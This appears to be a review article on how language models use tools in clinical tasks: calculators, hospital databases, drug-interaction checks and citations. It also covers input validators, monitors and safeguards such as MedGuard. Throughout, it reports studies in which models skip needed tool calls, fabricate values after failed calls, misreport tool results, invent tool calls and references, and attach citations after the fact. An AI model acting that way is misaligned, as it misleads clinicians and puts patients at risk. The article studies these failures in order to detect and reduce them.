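A final answer can also be correct despite a mistake in the working, because two errors may cancel out or a small one may stay within the 5% margin. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) graded the formula, the extracted values and the arithmetic separately on a cleaned version of the questions, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. So in nearly a fifth of all cases, GPT-4o had reached an acceptable number through faulty steps that might produce a wrong answer for another patient.

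### Wrong answers in the answer key

Later audits found that MedCalc-Bench contained many errors. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute each answer five times with web search and code, without seeing the original answer. They kept a new answer only when most runs agreed, which happened for 887 of the 1,047 questions. They estimate that at least 27% of the original answers were wrong or could not be computed from the notes.

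Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed answers themselves. They agreed with 37 of the recomputed answers and 10 of the originals. The researchers chose these cases for their disagreement, so the figures are weak evidence of either set's overall accuracy, but they support the recomputed answers where the two sets differ.

The original answers also show the risks of tools, because they came from a pipeline much like a tool-using model. GPT-4 extracted values from many of the notes, medical professionals checked the values, and scripts did the calculations. Each stage let errors through. In one case GPT-4 seems to have taken a haemoglobin value for albumin, and a script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, counted one feature twice. Another question asked for a sodium correction meant for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low. *MedCalc-Bench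 Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) audited the scripts and found more than 20 errors. In one script, a misspelling of "liver disease" left the points for that condition out of every affected patient's score.

Current models score much higher when the answers are corrected. Ye and colleagues tested four leading models in February 2026, all with web search and code. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers. Each scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected ones, somewhere between 79% and 92%. Anthropic had reported 61.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 with Python, and an attempt to reproduce that result suggests that Anthropic also used the original answers.

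### What calculators, code and formulas each contribute

The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* reports the clearest test of calculators, by Goodell and colleagues (2025). They compared agents that had calculators built for specific clinical tasks with agents that had only retrieval or only a code interpreter, and the agents with calculators did best. The first two rows of the table show these results, and the third shows the review's figures for *AgentMD*. The last three rows come from Krohn-Grimberghe, who collected published scores and also tested two mid-range models, GLM-4.6V and GLM-4.7, with the calculator's specification added to the question.

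| Model | What it received | Correct without | Correct with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-based agents | Purpose-built calculators | 36% | 95.2% |
| Llama-based agents | Purpose-built calculators | 12% | 84% |
| AgentMD, compared with GPT-4 | A library of calculators | 40.9% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4 | Code execution | 37.9% | 48.5% |
| GLM-4.6V | The written formula or rules | 51.9% | 81.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | The written formula or rules | 36.0% | 85.5% |

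The rows come from different sets of questions, so the gains are only roughly comparable, but they are consistent with one another. Code corrects arithmetic but not a misremembered formula. It raised GPT-4's score by 10.6 points, close to the 8% of answers that had gone wrong through arithmetic alone. Supplying the written formula fixes the formula error but leaves the arithmetic to the model. A calculator corrects both kinds of error, which would explain why it beat retrieval and code in the test by Goodell and colleagues. The remaining error rate was 16% for the Llama agents and 4.8% for the GPT agents.

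Much of what a calculator adds could therefore come from a document. GLM-4.6V gained about 30 points from text alone, as if a search had always found the right page. Both GLM models could run Python in every condition, though nobody had told them to, and GLM-4.6V may have used it even for its lower score. The models also didn't have to choose which calculator to use. A hospital's ordinary search system would have to find the right formula first, so the gain would probably be smaller.

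Krohn-Grimberghe also gave GPT-5.2-Thinking, with search and other tools, the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V got wrong in its best run. It solved 140 of them. If it also solved every question that GLM-4.6V got right, its overall accuracy would be 94.7%, or up to 97.4% after allowing for faulty and ambiguous questions. Krohn-Grimberghe attributes 5 to 13 points of the benchmark's difficulty to arithmetic and only 3 to 5 to extraction. That split is doubtful because the arithmetic figure is the gap between the GLM models and GPT-5.2, and a stronger model also reads notes better.

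### Agents with several tools

In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a larger set of tools for cancer care. One program outlined tumours on scans, and others predicted mutations from microscope slides. The agent could also use a calculator, search PubMed and Google, and query OncoKB, a database of cancer mutations and the drugs that target them. After the tool calls, it retrieved passages from about 6,800 medical documents.

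The researchers wrote 20 simulated patient cases and listed 109 statements that good answers should contain. GPT-4 alone supplied 30.3% of them, and the agent, which could use tools, supplied 87.2%. The agent made 56 of the 64 tool calls that the cases required. Four experts judged 91% of the statements in its answers correct, 6.5% wrong and 2.4% harmful.

The researchers added the tools and document retrieval together, so it is impossible to tell how much of that 57-point gain came from the tools. GPT-4 alone also could not examine the scans and slides, which the agent accessed through its tools. For some patients it could give only a hypothetical answer, because it could not tell whether the tumour had grown. Part of the gain therefore reflects access to the patient's data more than better reasoning. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review, concludes that the study shows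 technical feasibility but not clinical effectiveness, which seems right given that it tested 20 simulated cases.

Success with the tools depended heavily on the model. When Ferber and colleagues gave the same tools to two open models, Llama-3 70B completed 39.1% of the required calls successfully and Mixtral 8x7B only 7.8%. Both often chose a suitable tool but filled in its arguments wrongly. Some of the tools were also statistical models that could make mistakes. For one patient, GPT-4 used one of these to outline the tumour on two scans, then used the calculator to find that it had grown by a factor of 3.89. The division was correct, but the researchers had no expert outlines to check the two areas against.

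In a much larger test, MIRA, the hospital agent, worked on 574 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. It ran on GPT-4o, with a second OpenAI model for planning. It questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests, made a diagnosis and prescribed treatment. On 311 of the cases, it reached the right diagnosis 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians who had the same information available.

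Ferber and colleagues did not test MIRA without its tools, and the comparison would mean little because the agent would have had no test results. MIRA also did not retrieve guidelines, so document retrieval can't explain its score. It may have outscored the physicians partly because it requested more blood tests, 51.1% of those in the original records compared with the physicians' 28.3%. The physicians also had to use an unfamiliar interface and question the patient by typing, which may have discouraged them from ordering more.

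Adding tools and steps sometimes brings smaller gains. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) found only modest improvements from agent designs, which used more than ten times as many tokens and took more than twice as long. Safeguards inside the agents filtered out 89.9% of hallucinations, but hallucinations remained common.

### Finding the data in a hospital database

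In most calculation tests, models are told which score to calculate and given notes that contain the values. Zhu and colleagues provided neither. They built a database of 49,419 patients, mostly from MIMIC-IV, and wrote 118 tasks in the loose language of a busy clinician. For example, a task might ask how worrying a patient's chest pain is without mentioning the HEART score, a standard way to estimate the risk. The model had to choose the calculators, write database queries to find the inputs, and compute the results. It could also search the web and run Python.

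| Model | Right calculators chosen | Required data found | Results numerically correct | Python calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 71% | 34% | 3.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 54% | 28% | 1.68 |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 53% | 27% | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 55% | 26% | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12% | 19% | 1% | 3.41 |

These are the top four of 23 models and one of the weakest. Newer models have replaced all of them and would probably score higher, but the results still show how quickly errors add up when a model has to find everything itself. If a model had a 71% chance of finding each value, independently of the others, it would find all the inputs for a three-input calculator only 36% of the time. Missing data alone could therefore explain most of Claude Opus 4.5's wrong results.

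Zhu and colleagues partly attribute the poor results to the models' tendency not to run code. The table only weakly supports this explanation. GPT-5 hardly ever used Python, yet it scored about the same as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Llama 3.1 used it more than three times per task and got almost nothing right, since running code cannot correct a calculation that starts with the wrong formula or data.

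The queries were a major problem. Models guessed the names of tables and columns, then kept using the same approach after the database returned errors. Zhu and colleagues added tools that list the tables and describe their contents, because every model invented parts of the database without them. Extra reasoning did not help. In one version of Qwen3, it raised the share of correct results from 7.4% to 7.9% but lowered the share of required data found from 38% to 31%, probably because the model relied more on what it had learned in training.

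Training can change this behaviour. The researchers trained a small 4-billion-parameter model on examples that planned the whole task, looked up each calculator's rules, queried the database and ran code. After training, the model found 71% of the required data, up from 9% and level with Claude Opus 4.5. It got 15% of results correct, up from 3% but less than half of Claude's share. The training covered planning as well as tools, so the gain can't be attributed to tool use alone, and finding as much of the required data as Claude evidently did not make up for the weaker model.

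### What strong models still need

A model that already calculates well gains less from a calculator, but how much less is uncertain for the newest models. Ye and colleagues gave search and code to all four models they tested, so their study did not measure how those models perform unaided. The gain is probably small for simple point scores. In a separate test of 80 patients with pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung, MIRA had no calculator for CURB-65, a pneumonia score that gives one point for each of five criteria. Nobody had told it to use the score, but it cited CURB-65 when explaining its decisions. It admitted every patient who needed a hospital bed, along with some who did not.

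Calculators are more useful for formulas that contain logarithms and exponents, or that exist in several versions. MELD, which estimates the severity of liver disease, has been revised more than once, and Krohn-Grimberghe found that models sometimes recalled a different version from the one the question required. A hospital can install one version of a calculator, test it and replace it when the formula changes, which it can't do with a formula in a model's parameters. A calculator also leaves a record of its inputs, so a pharmacist can check three numbers instead of a page of reasoning.

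By contrast, even a better model could not learn a patient's latest potassium result in training, so someone has to supply it or the model has to look it up. When models worked from free-text notes, a common mistake was taking values from the wrong hospital stay. A database query can avoid this by sorting the results by time and returning the newest. The newest value is not always the right one, though. MedCalc-Bench generally requires values from the first day of admission, and some severity scores are valid only with those.

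Drug interactions need an exact lookup for a different reason. A patient who takes n medicines has

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs that might interact, which is 45 pairs for ten medicines. A model may know the famous interactions well but, as with the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues studied, not the rare ones. A program can check all 45 pairs against a database every time. The check should run automatically on every prescription, because a model that sees no danger has little reason to request it, and even the oncology agent missed one in eight of the tool calls it needed.

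MIRA had no drug-interaction database among its 11 tools, yet a physician who reviewed its treatment of 56 patients found no severe interactions and no doses unsuited to the patient's kidneys. With so few patients, however, the true rate of severe interactions could still be as high as about 5%, and the eight conditions tested are mostly treated with common drugs.

An interaction check also depends on a complete list of medicines. When MIRA recorded what patients were taking at home, it captured 95.2% of the drugs in the hospital's record. If the omissions were independent, a patient with ten medicines would have a 61% chance of a complete list. The omissions probably cluster in fewer patients, but for those patients the database could not flag interactions involving a missing drug.

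## How do errors arise when tool use goes unchecked?

A drug's label may require a lower dose when a patient's kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from less than 30 millilitres of blood per minute. Suppose a doctor asks a model whether this applies to a woman of 80 who weighs 60 kilograms and has a creatinine of 1.5 milligrams per decilitre. The Cockcroft-Gault formula gives

$$\frac{(140-80)\times 60}{72\times 1.5}\times 0.85 = 28.3$$

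so she needs the lower dose. The factor of 0.85 applies only to women. If the model leaves out her sex, a calculator that assumes a man by default returns 33.3, and she gets the full dose. The arithmetic is correct, and nothing about 33.3 looks wrong.

### One patient, several wrong results

Other mistakes with the same patient have different effects:

| Mistake | Result returned | Result with the right input |
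|---|---|---|
| Sex left out | 33.3 | 28.3 |
| Creatinine entered as 133, its value in micromoles per litre | 0.3 | 28.3 |
| Weight estimated at 60 kg, though she weighs 64 kg | 28.3 | 30.2 |
| Yesterday's creatinine of 1.5 used, though today's is 3.0 | 28.3 | 14.2 |

Only the unit error, which *From Scores to Steps* also uses as an example, gives an obviously impossible number. The weight error could start in the patient's chart. In *Renal Dose-Adjustment Concordance in Critically Ill Patients with AKI and CKD*, the hospital's records did not consistently distinguish measured weights from estimates.

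The old laboratory value comes from a test case in *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026), where a patient's creatinine doubled from 1.5 to 3.0 in a day and she stopped producing urine. Creatinine takes time to build up after the kidneys fail, so even 14.2, the result from today's value, would be too high. The formula is unsuitable for such a patient whatever the inputs.

The formula can also suit a stable patient poorly. In *Renal Dose Adjustment in European Primary Care*, Dworakowska, Małyszko and Bujalska-Zadrożny (2026) explain that Cockcroft-Gault came mainly from studies of men under 70 and is no longer recommended for routine estimates. They prefer a newer equation, CKD-EPI 2021, which gives about 35 for the woman of 80, adjusted to a standard body size. But many drug labels still base their thresholds on Cockcroft-Gault, so a model that uses the newer equation may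 apply the label wrongly. The result can also depend on which weight is used. For a 63-year-old woman with obesity, Dworakowska and colleagues got 77 with her actual weight and 55 with an adjusted weight, which put her above or below the threshold of 60 for a blood pressure drug.

Tool use can also fail before the calculator runs or after it has finished:

| Failure | In the kidney example | What a log of tool calls would show |
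|---|---|---|
| No call when one is needed | The model estimates the clearance from memory | No call |
| Wrong tool | It uses a calculator for a different kidney measure | A call to the wrong calculator |
| Wrong arguments | It leaves out her sex | A call without her sex |
| Faulty or outdated tool | The calculator lacks the factor of 0.85 | Right inputs, wrong result |
| Invented call or result | The answer cites a calculation that never ran | No call |
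| Result ignored or misreported | The calculator returns 28.3, but the answer gives 33 | A result that differs from the answer |
| Failed call filled in by guesswork | The calculator times out, but the answer gives a number | An error or an empty result |

### How often each failure happens

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured several of these failures in 19 models. A fifth of its 1,000 tasks were medical and a fifth were legal. In the 750 tasks that needed a tool, the tool returned a different value from the one a model would probably remember, so the answer showed whether the model had used the tool's value.

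| Model | Used the tool correctly | Made no call | Ignored the result | Added invented data | Called a tool when none was needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

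Grok-4.3 scored highest of the 19 models. On tasks that needed a tool, the most common failure for every model except Llama 3.1 8B was not calling one. The models rarely invented data, but the tools in this test always returned something usable, so this may not hold when a tool fails.

Some agents report a result without calling any tool. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) found this in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, on tasks with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. This was largely because models often wrote a tool request and a final answer together, and the surrounding software accepted the answer without running the request. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software but in 93.5% when it used the standard format for tool calls. Such rates therefore depend on the software as well as the model, and a hospital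 can lower them without changing the model.

Errors can come from wrong inputs or faulty tools, and the two are easiest to tell apart in medical calculation. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote 55 calculators and a small model, Qwen3-8B, extracted the inputs. Qwen3-8B extracted 97.5% of the values correctly, but only 86.7% of the 1,100 final answers were right. Of the 146 wrong answers, 80 involved an extraction error. In one, the model did not infer high cholesterol from a patient's use of atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, so a heart risk score came out as 4 instead of 5.

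The other 66 errors arose after correct extraction, mostly in the calculators. One program for converting doses between steroids searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", found it inside the longer word, and returned 4.89 milligrams instead of 6.03. People make such mistakes too. Krohn-Grimberghe found wrong coefficients for CKD-EPI in the official calculators of MedCalc-Bench.

Models often use a faulty tool result even when they can find the right answer themselves. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) secretly altered the output of a code tool on arithmetic problems. Across 14 models, errors of up to a factor of two reached the final answer in 35.5% of cases, and errors of between a factor of two and a factor of about 100 did so in 24.5%. Two GPT models and two open models from the same company solved 85% to 94% of the problems without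 the tool, yet gave the altered number for about half or more of the problems they could solve. Some models' written reasoning included doubts about the result and even the correct value, but their final answers still gave the false one, usually with no warning.

Soni counts it as a failure when a model rejects a surprising tool result, while Yang and colleagues count it as a failure when the model accepts one. Both views are reasonable, because a surprising creatinine result may be a laboratory mix-up or the first sign of kidney failure. As with retrieved documents, no fixed rule about what to trust works, so the tool's reliability has to be established separately.

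### When a tool fails without an error message

A tool may fail while appearing to succeed. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) calls this a silent failure if the information is insufficient for the task and nothing reveals the problem. Hospital databases are prone to such failures. In databases that use FHIR, a common format for health records, one malformed search term can return an empty list instead of an error, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026). A model might then take an empty allergy list to mean that the patient has no allergies.

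*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash fabricated less often when a failed tool call returned an explicit error. The model requested facts from simulated internal systems, such as a patient's latest haemoglobin, and every call failed. In 14.1% of 688 cases, its answer stated a value that the tool had not supplied or gave a false reason for withholding it. Under the same instructions, this never happened when the tool reported an error, but it happened 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success with the value blanked out.

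Two other studies found similar results. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models on tasks such as booking travel and managing files. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% with a plausible wrong value. The second figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where Kraishan had introduced none. Some of those reports were justified, since the simulated systems produced errors of their own. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that models confidently made up information in between 6% and 26% of runs with a failed tool. The rate reached 38% when the tool returned partial data, and it depended more on the type of fault than on the model.

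An easy remedy is for the tool to report an error whenever it lacks a usable value. For example, a kidney function calculator that is not given the patient's sex should return "sex missing" instead of a number.

### Does reasoning training increase invented tool use?

Developers train many recent models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested whether this training makes models invent tools. They wrote requests that each needed a specific tool from a set of 296, then supplied either no tool or an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to say that the necessary tool was missing.

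When Qwen2.5-7B had no tools available, it invented a tool or a tool's output in 34.8% of cases. The rate was 41.4% after training that rewarded successful tool use without written reasoning, and 90.2% after otherwise identical training that required the model to reason in writing first. Training on mathematics problems, which involved no tools, also raised the rate.

This is good evidence that such training can have this effect in small models, but weaker evidence that reasoning itself is the cause. The version with reasoning also learned the task much better, scoring 0.45 instead of 0.28, so it may instead have learned more strongly that calling tools earns a reward. Switching reasoning on in a finished model had a smaller effect. For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 5.1% to 8.8% with no tool and from 46.6% to 50.7% with an irrelevant one.

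Results on how longer reasoning affects other failures are mixed. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with closely related models that did not reason at length. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their approach more often, and they completed the tasks about as well. In Yang and colleagues' tests, however, the reasoning versions of two Qwen models adopted fewer plausible but false results from all three types of tool. A hospital therefore cannot assume that longer reasoning will make a model's tool use more or less reliable. Yin and colleagues trained a model further so that it invented tools less often, but it then became worse at its tasks.

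### How errors accumulate

Setting the woman's dose might take ten steps, from finding her record to writing the prescription. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, all ten succeed with probability

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$$

so nearly one attempt in five contains an error. To bring the whole task up to 98%, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

Errors at different steps are not independent, partly because one cause can produce several. If the model opens the wrong patient's record, the age, weight and creatinine will all be wrong, and a badly written note can also cause several values to be misread. The simple calculation ignores this clustering, so it somewhat overstates the risk of at least one error. Zhong and colleagues' calculators needed about six inputs each. If errors were independent at the study's extraction error rate, about 14%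 of cases would have had a wrong input, but only 7% had both an extraction error and a wrong answer. Clustering may explain part of the gap, and in other cases a wrong input probably left the answer unchanged.

An early mistake can also cause later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models are more likely to make errors when their context contains their own earlier errors. This makes it harder to recover from a mistake, but it doesn't change the chance of a flawless attempt, which depends only on how likely each step is to be correct when all the steps before it were.

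Gurram measured the effect of a single early error by changing one argument in an agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value, such as another patient's identifier. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. When the agent's calls produced no error messages, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. After getting the odd result, agents rarely repeated the call with the correct value. The models were mostly from 2024 and early 2025, and the software gave them no list of the tools' arguments, which helps explain why the error rate was high even without the change.

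A later step can correct an error if it brings in new evidence that contradicts the error and nobody has acted on the error yet. A dosing program that receives only the number 33.3 cannot detect that it should be 28.3. A program that also reads the patient's record could recalculate the number if the record shows that she is a woman. Asking the model to check its own work adds no new evidence. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review, cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors without outside help, while a far more accurate model corrected only 16.7%, perhaps because its remaining errors were harder to find.

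If later steps repair a share r of the errors, the chance of success becomes

$$\bigl(1 - 0.02\,(1-r)\bigr)^{10}$$

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, agents recovered correctly from 19% to 68% of tool failures. If a tool had a 2% chance of failing at each step, a ten-step task would succeed about 85% to 94% of the time at those recovery rates. The success rate would probably be near the lower end for silent errors, where the tool gives no sign that it has failed.

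### Checks on inputs

Software can check a tool call before running it. The validator in *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for testing tool calls, rejects a call if a required field is missing, a value has the wrong type, a number is out of range, or an option is not on the permitted list. If sex is a required field with no default, the calculator cannot return 33.3 when the model leaves it out.

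A model might fill in a missing field with a guess. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a study in which models tended to invent plausible values for missing fields instead of asking the user. If a model guessed that a patient was "male", the value would pass every format check even if it were wrong. It is safer for the software to copy sex and date of birth directly from the record, so the model can't guess them.

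Units need a separate check. The calculator can require a unit with each number and do the conversion itself, and a range check would reject a creatinine of 133 milligrams per decilitre. The clinical calculators in *LabFactory* (2026) return implausible or inconsistent inputs to the model so that it can extract them again. But 132 kilograms is a possible weight, so if 132 pounds were entered as 132 kilograms, only a comparison with the patient's earlier weights or height would expose the error. Range checks also cannot detect that a creatinine value is from last week, so the calculator should require the date of each laboratory value.

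Zhong and colleagues gave the extraction model a list of each calculator's fields, permitted units and categories, along with three worked examples. Removing the list and the examples lowered final accuracy from 86.7% to 79.2%. Even the full version made 80 extraction errors, because a correctly formatted value can still be wrong, such as a "no" for high cholesterol when the patient has it.

### Checks on results

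A log of every call, with its inputs and output, makes several failures easy to find. If the log contains no kidney calculation, the model invented the one in its answer. If the logged result is 28.3 but the answer gives 33, the model misreported the result. Someone who reads only the answer will miss both errors. Gurram scored 306 runs of Gemini 2.0 Flash in two ways. A crude check for matching words passed 63.4% of the answers, while a program that compared them with the logged calls and the correct tool results passed 5.6%.

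That program had access to the right answers, which a hospital's software would not have. Gurram also tested a simple monitor without this access, which stopped an agent after a second failed call or if its answer contained a number that appeared in no tool output. On tasks with verifiable answers, the monitor stopped GPT-4o-mini 186 times. Without the monitor, the model had answered 100 of those tasks wrongly, fewer than the 130 expected if 186 tasks were stopped at random. This was partly because the number check flagged dates and list numbers.

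Sethi and colleagues told Gemini to state before each answer whether retrieval had succeeded or failed, which reduced unsupported values and false excuses from 14.1% to 0.9%. Telling it to verify the result, without a set way to report failure, reduced them only to 6.5%. Every result in the test was unusable, so the figures do not show how often Gemini would wrongly report failure when the tool had worked. General instructions to check results reduced the use of false results in Yang and colleagues' tests but made no difference in Kraishan's.

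Repeating a calculation helps only if something changes between runs. Extracting the data from the notes again might find the patient's sex, and a calculator by another developer might handle hydrocortisone correctly. Repetition can also reveal that a model has no stable answer. When Hambrick and colleagues asked chatbots the same dosing question three times in 2025, ChatGPT's highest daily dose exceeded its lowest by 469% on average. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because a model can make the same mistake twice.

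Calculators themselves need testing before use. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 look up the rules, then check each program against eight randomly chosen examples and repair it. Together these steps raised the programs' accuracy when given correct inputs from 74.5% to 94.9%. Eight random examples did not expose the hydrocortisone fault, but one test for each steroid would have.

### Actions that change a record

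Mistakes matter more when an agent can order a drug or edit a record. Before acting, the software can show a clinician the patient's name, the current entry, the proposed change and the inputs behind it, then wait for approval. In the case of the 80-year-old woman, a clinician who saw only "clearance 33.3, full dose" would have little chance of noticing that her sex was missing from the inputs.

Some errors at this stage are visible. In tests of the model behind *Cura 1T* (2026), the record system rejected many requests because of a missing field or a wrong code, although the model had often chosen the right clinical action. A timeout is more dangerous because the model can't tell whether the system saved the order. Trying again creates a duplicate if the order was saved, and stopping leaves the patient without the drug if it wasn't.

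*MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests an automatic safeguard for these cases in a simulated record system. When an agent reads data, MedGuard rereads the record and checks that the result belongs to the right patient and is final. Before an agent adds an entry, MedGuard lists similar entries, and after a timeout it looks for a new one. If it finds exactly one, it treats the order as placed, and if it finds none, it tries once more.

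Tests of MedGuard, which checks agents' tool use, introduced faults such as outdated results, another patient's data and timeouts into tasks that each model could otherwise complete. The agents failed 32% to 68% of the time without MedGuard, depending on the model, and adding it raised success by 14 to 47 percentage points. In 60 cases where the system had saved an order but then timed out, one version of Qwen3-8B created 51 duplicate orders when told simply to retry, 5 with no special instructions, and none with MedGuard. In three of four models, MedGuard also outperformed written instructions to make the same checks by 14 to 19 points.

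All the models were small, with at most 20 billion parameters, and MedGuard did not make every model safer. Among 202 faults in tasks that required a change to the record, the number that ended in a forbidden change fell from 67 to 5 for Gemma 3 but rose from 22 to 71 for Phi-4-mini. MedGuard also assumes that new entries appear immediately and that nobody else is editing the record. When Zhan and colleagues briefly hid a saved order from the follow-up check, all four models tested failed in all 60 cases. The second assumption is routinely false in real hospitals, where a nurse may enter the same order while the agent is waiting.

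Stopping more calls can also prevent necessary work. In one set of tasks, MedGuard cut Qwen3.5's forbidden changes from 12 to none, but the model's successes also fell from 481 to 297 out of 732. MedGuard replaced detailed error messages with a general notice that verification had failed, so the model kept sending the same invalid request and never wrote the orders.

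## Do citations and automatic checks expose the remaining errors?

Software can check a tool call against a fixed format, but a prose answer has no such format. To expose errors in prose, developers usually either attach a source to each statement so that the reader can look it up, or have a second program compare each statement with the evidence and rewrite any that the evidence doesn't support.

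### Four questions about a citation

Suppose an answer warns a doctor that trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole strengthens the effect of warfarin, and cites a guideline. The warning is true, but the citation can still fail:

| Question | Example of a failure | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | No organisation ever published such a guideline | Looking it up in a database |
| Does it support the claim? | The guideline discusses a different antibiotic | Reading the passage |
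| Did the model rely on it? | The model wrote the warning from memory, then picked a passage that matched | Changing the passage and asking again |
| Is the source right? | A newer edition has replaced the guideline | A record of replaced and retracted documents |

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, points out that a list of sources often shows only that the sources exist, and sometimes doesn't show even that.

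### Invented references and wrong identifiers

In September 2026 Shin, Lee and colleagues reported that leading models often cite the wrong medical papers. According to Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), they had three models write 270 reviews of cardiology topics with web search, then compared all 8,050 references with PubMed. They found faults in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. In 77% of the faulty references, the PubMed identifier, which should lead to the cited paper, belonged to a different article. Only 0.6% were entirely invented.

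A wrong identifier does not show that the model cited a real paper for a claim the paper does not contain, which is how Yesil Science describes these cases. The model may have named the right paper and got only the identifier wrong, in which case a reader can find the paper by its title. The error rates are therefore weak evidence of whether the cited papers support the reviews.

*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found a similar pattern in 2,736 references on orthopaedic surgery. The identifier was wrong in 37.3% of them, and 7.1% of the references were invented. Only 49.3% were correct in every detail. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found better results in cardiology, where no tool invented a reference in lists of up to ten. In longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, all after the eleventh. Keeping lists short does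 not guarantee that every reference is real, though, since the orthopaedic lists averaged only about eight references.

A program can catch most of these faults. Shin and colleagues tested an automatic check on 270 references that experts had already judged, and it found 60 of the 62 faulty ones. Its specificity was 98.6%, which implies about three false alarms among the 208 sound references. Such a check has to look up each reference in a reliable database, because appearing in another paper's bibliography is weak evidence that a reference is real. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 published review articles and 10.6 per 10,000 papers of other types. The fakes had correct formatting, plausible dates and the names of real researchers.

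### Support for the claim

A model can cite a real paper that doesn't address the statement it is cited for. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, using a program called SourceCheckup. It generates questions like those on medical forums, collects a model's answer and sources, splits the answer into statements and has GPT-4 compare each statement with the sources. Stanford HAI reported that in an earlier round of this work, GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of doctors more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

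The study covered seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of responses, and some contradicted them. GPT-4o with web search was among the better systems, yet about 30% of its statements lacked support and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported.

Those last two figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in the same responses. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, a response with five statements would be fully supported 17% of the time, but more than half of GPT-4o's responses were fully supported. So one bad citation is probably a reason to distrust the rest of an answer.

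The models in Wu and colleagues' study are now old, and an unsupported statement can still be true. But few researchers have repeated such a detailed check on medical retrieval systems. Of the 157 studies in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, only 14% verified evidence in fine detail. Forty-one of the studies used another language model as a judge, and only 15 of these reported any measure against the judge's biases.

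### Citations added after the answer

A cited source can support a statement that the model wrote from memory. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and helped cause the model to write it. A model that has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany might write this and then look for a passage that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. Readers cannot detect it from the answer because the citation looks the same as a faithful one.

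Wallat and colleagues estimated that up to 57% of citations in their experiment were post-rationalised. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control. The model answered questions from five passages and cited one passage for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words from one of the model's sentences into a passage it had not cited, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which now contained the four words.

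Citations moved like this for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 2.9% on a set about web pages. In another version of the test, the researchers planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited elsewhere. The model cited that passage every time without the planted words and in 79% to 90% of cases with them, so the high rate is not evidence of post-rationalisation. The original study had no such control, so its 57% is hard to interpret.

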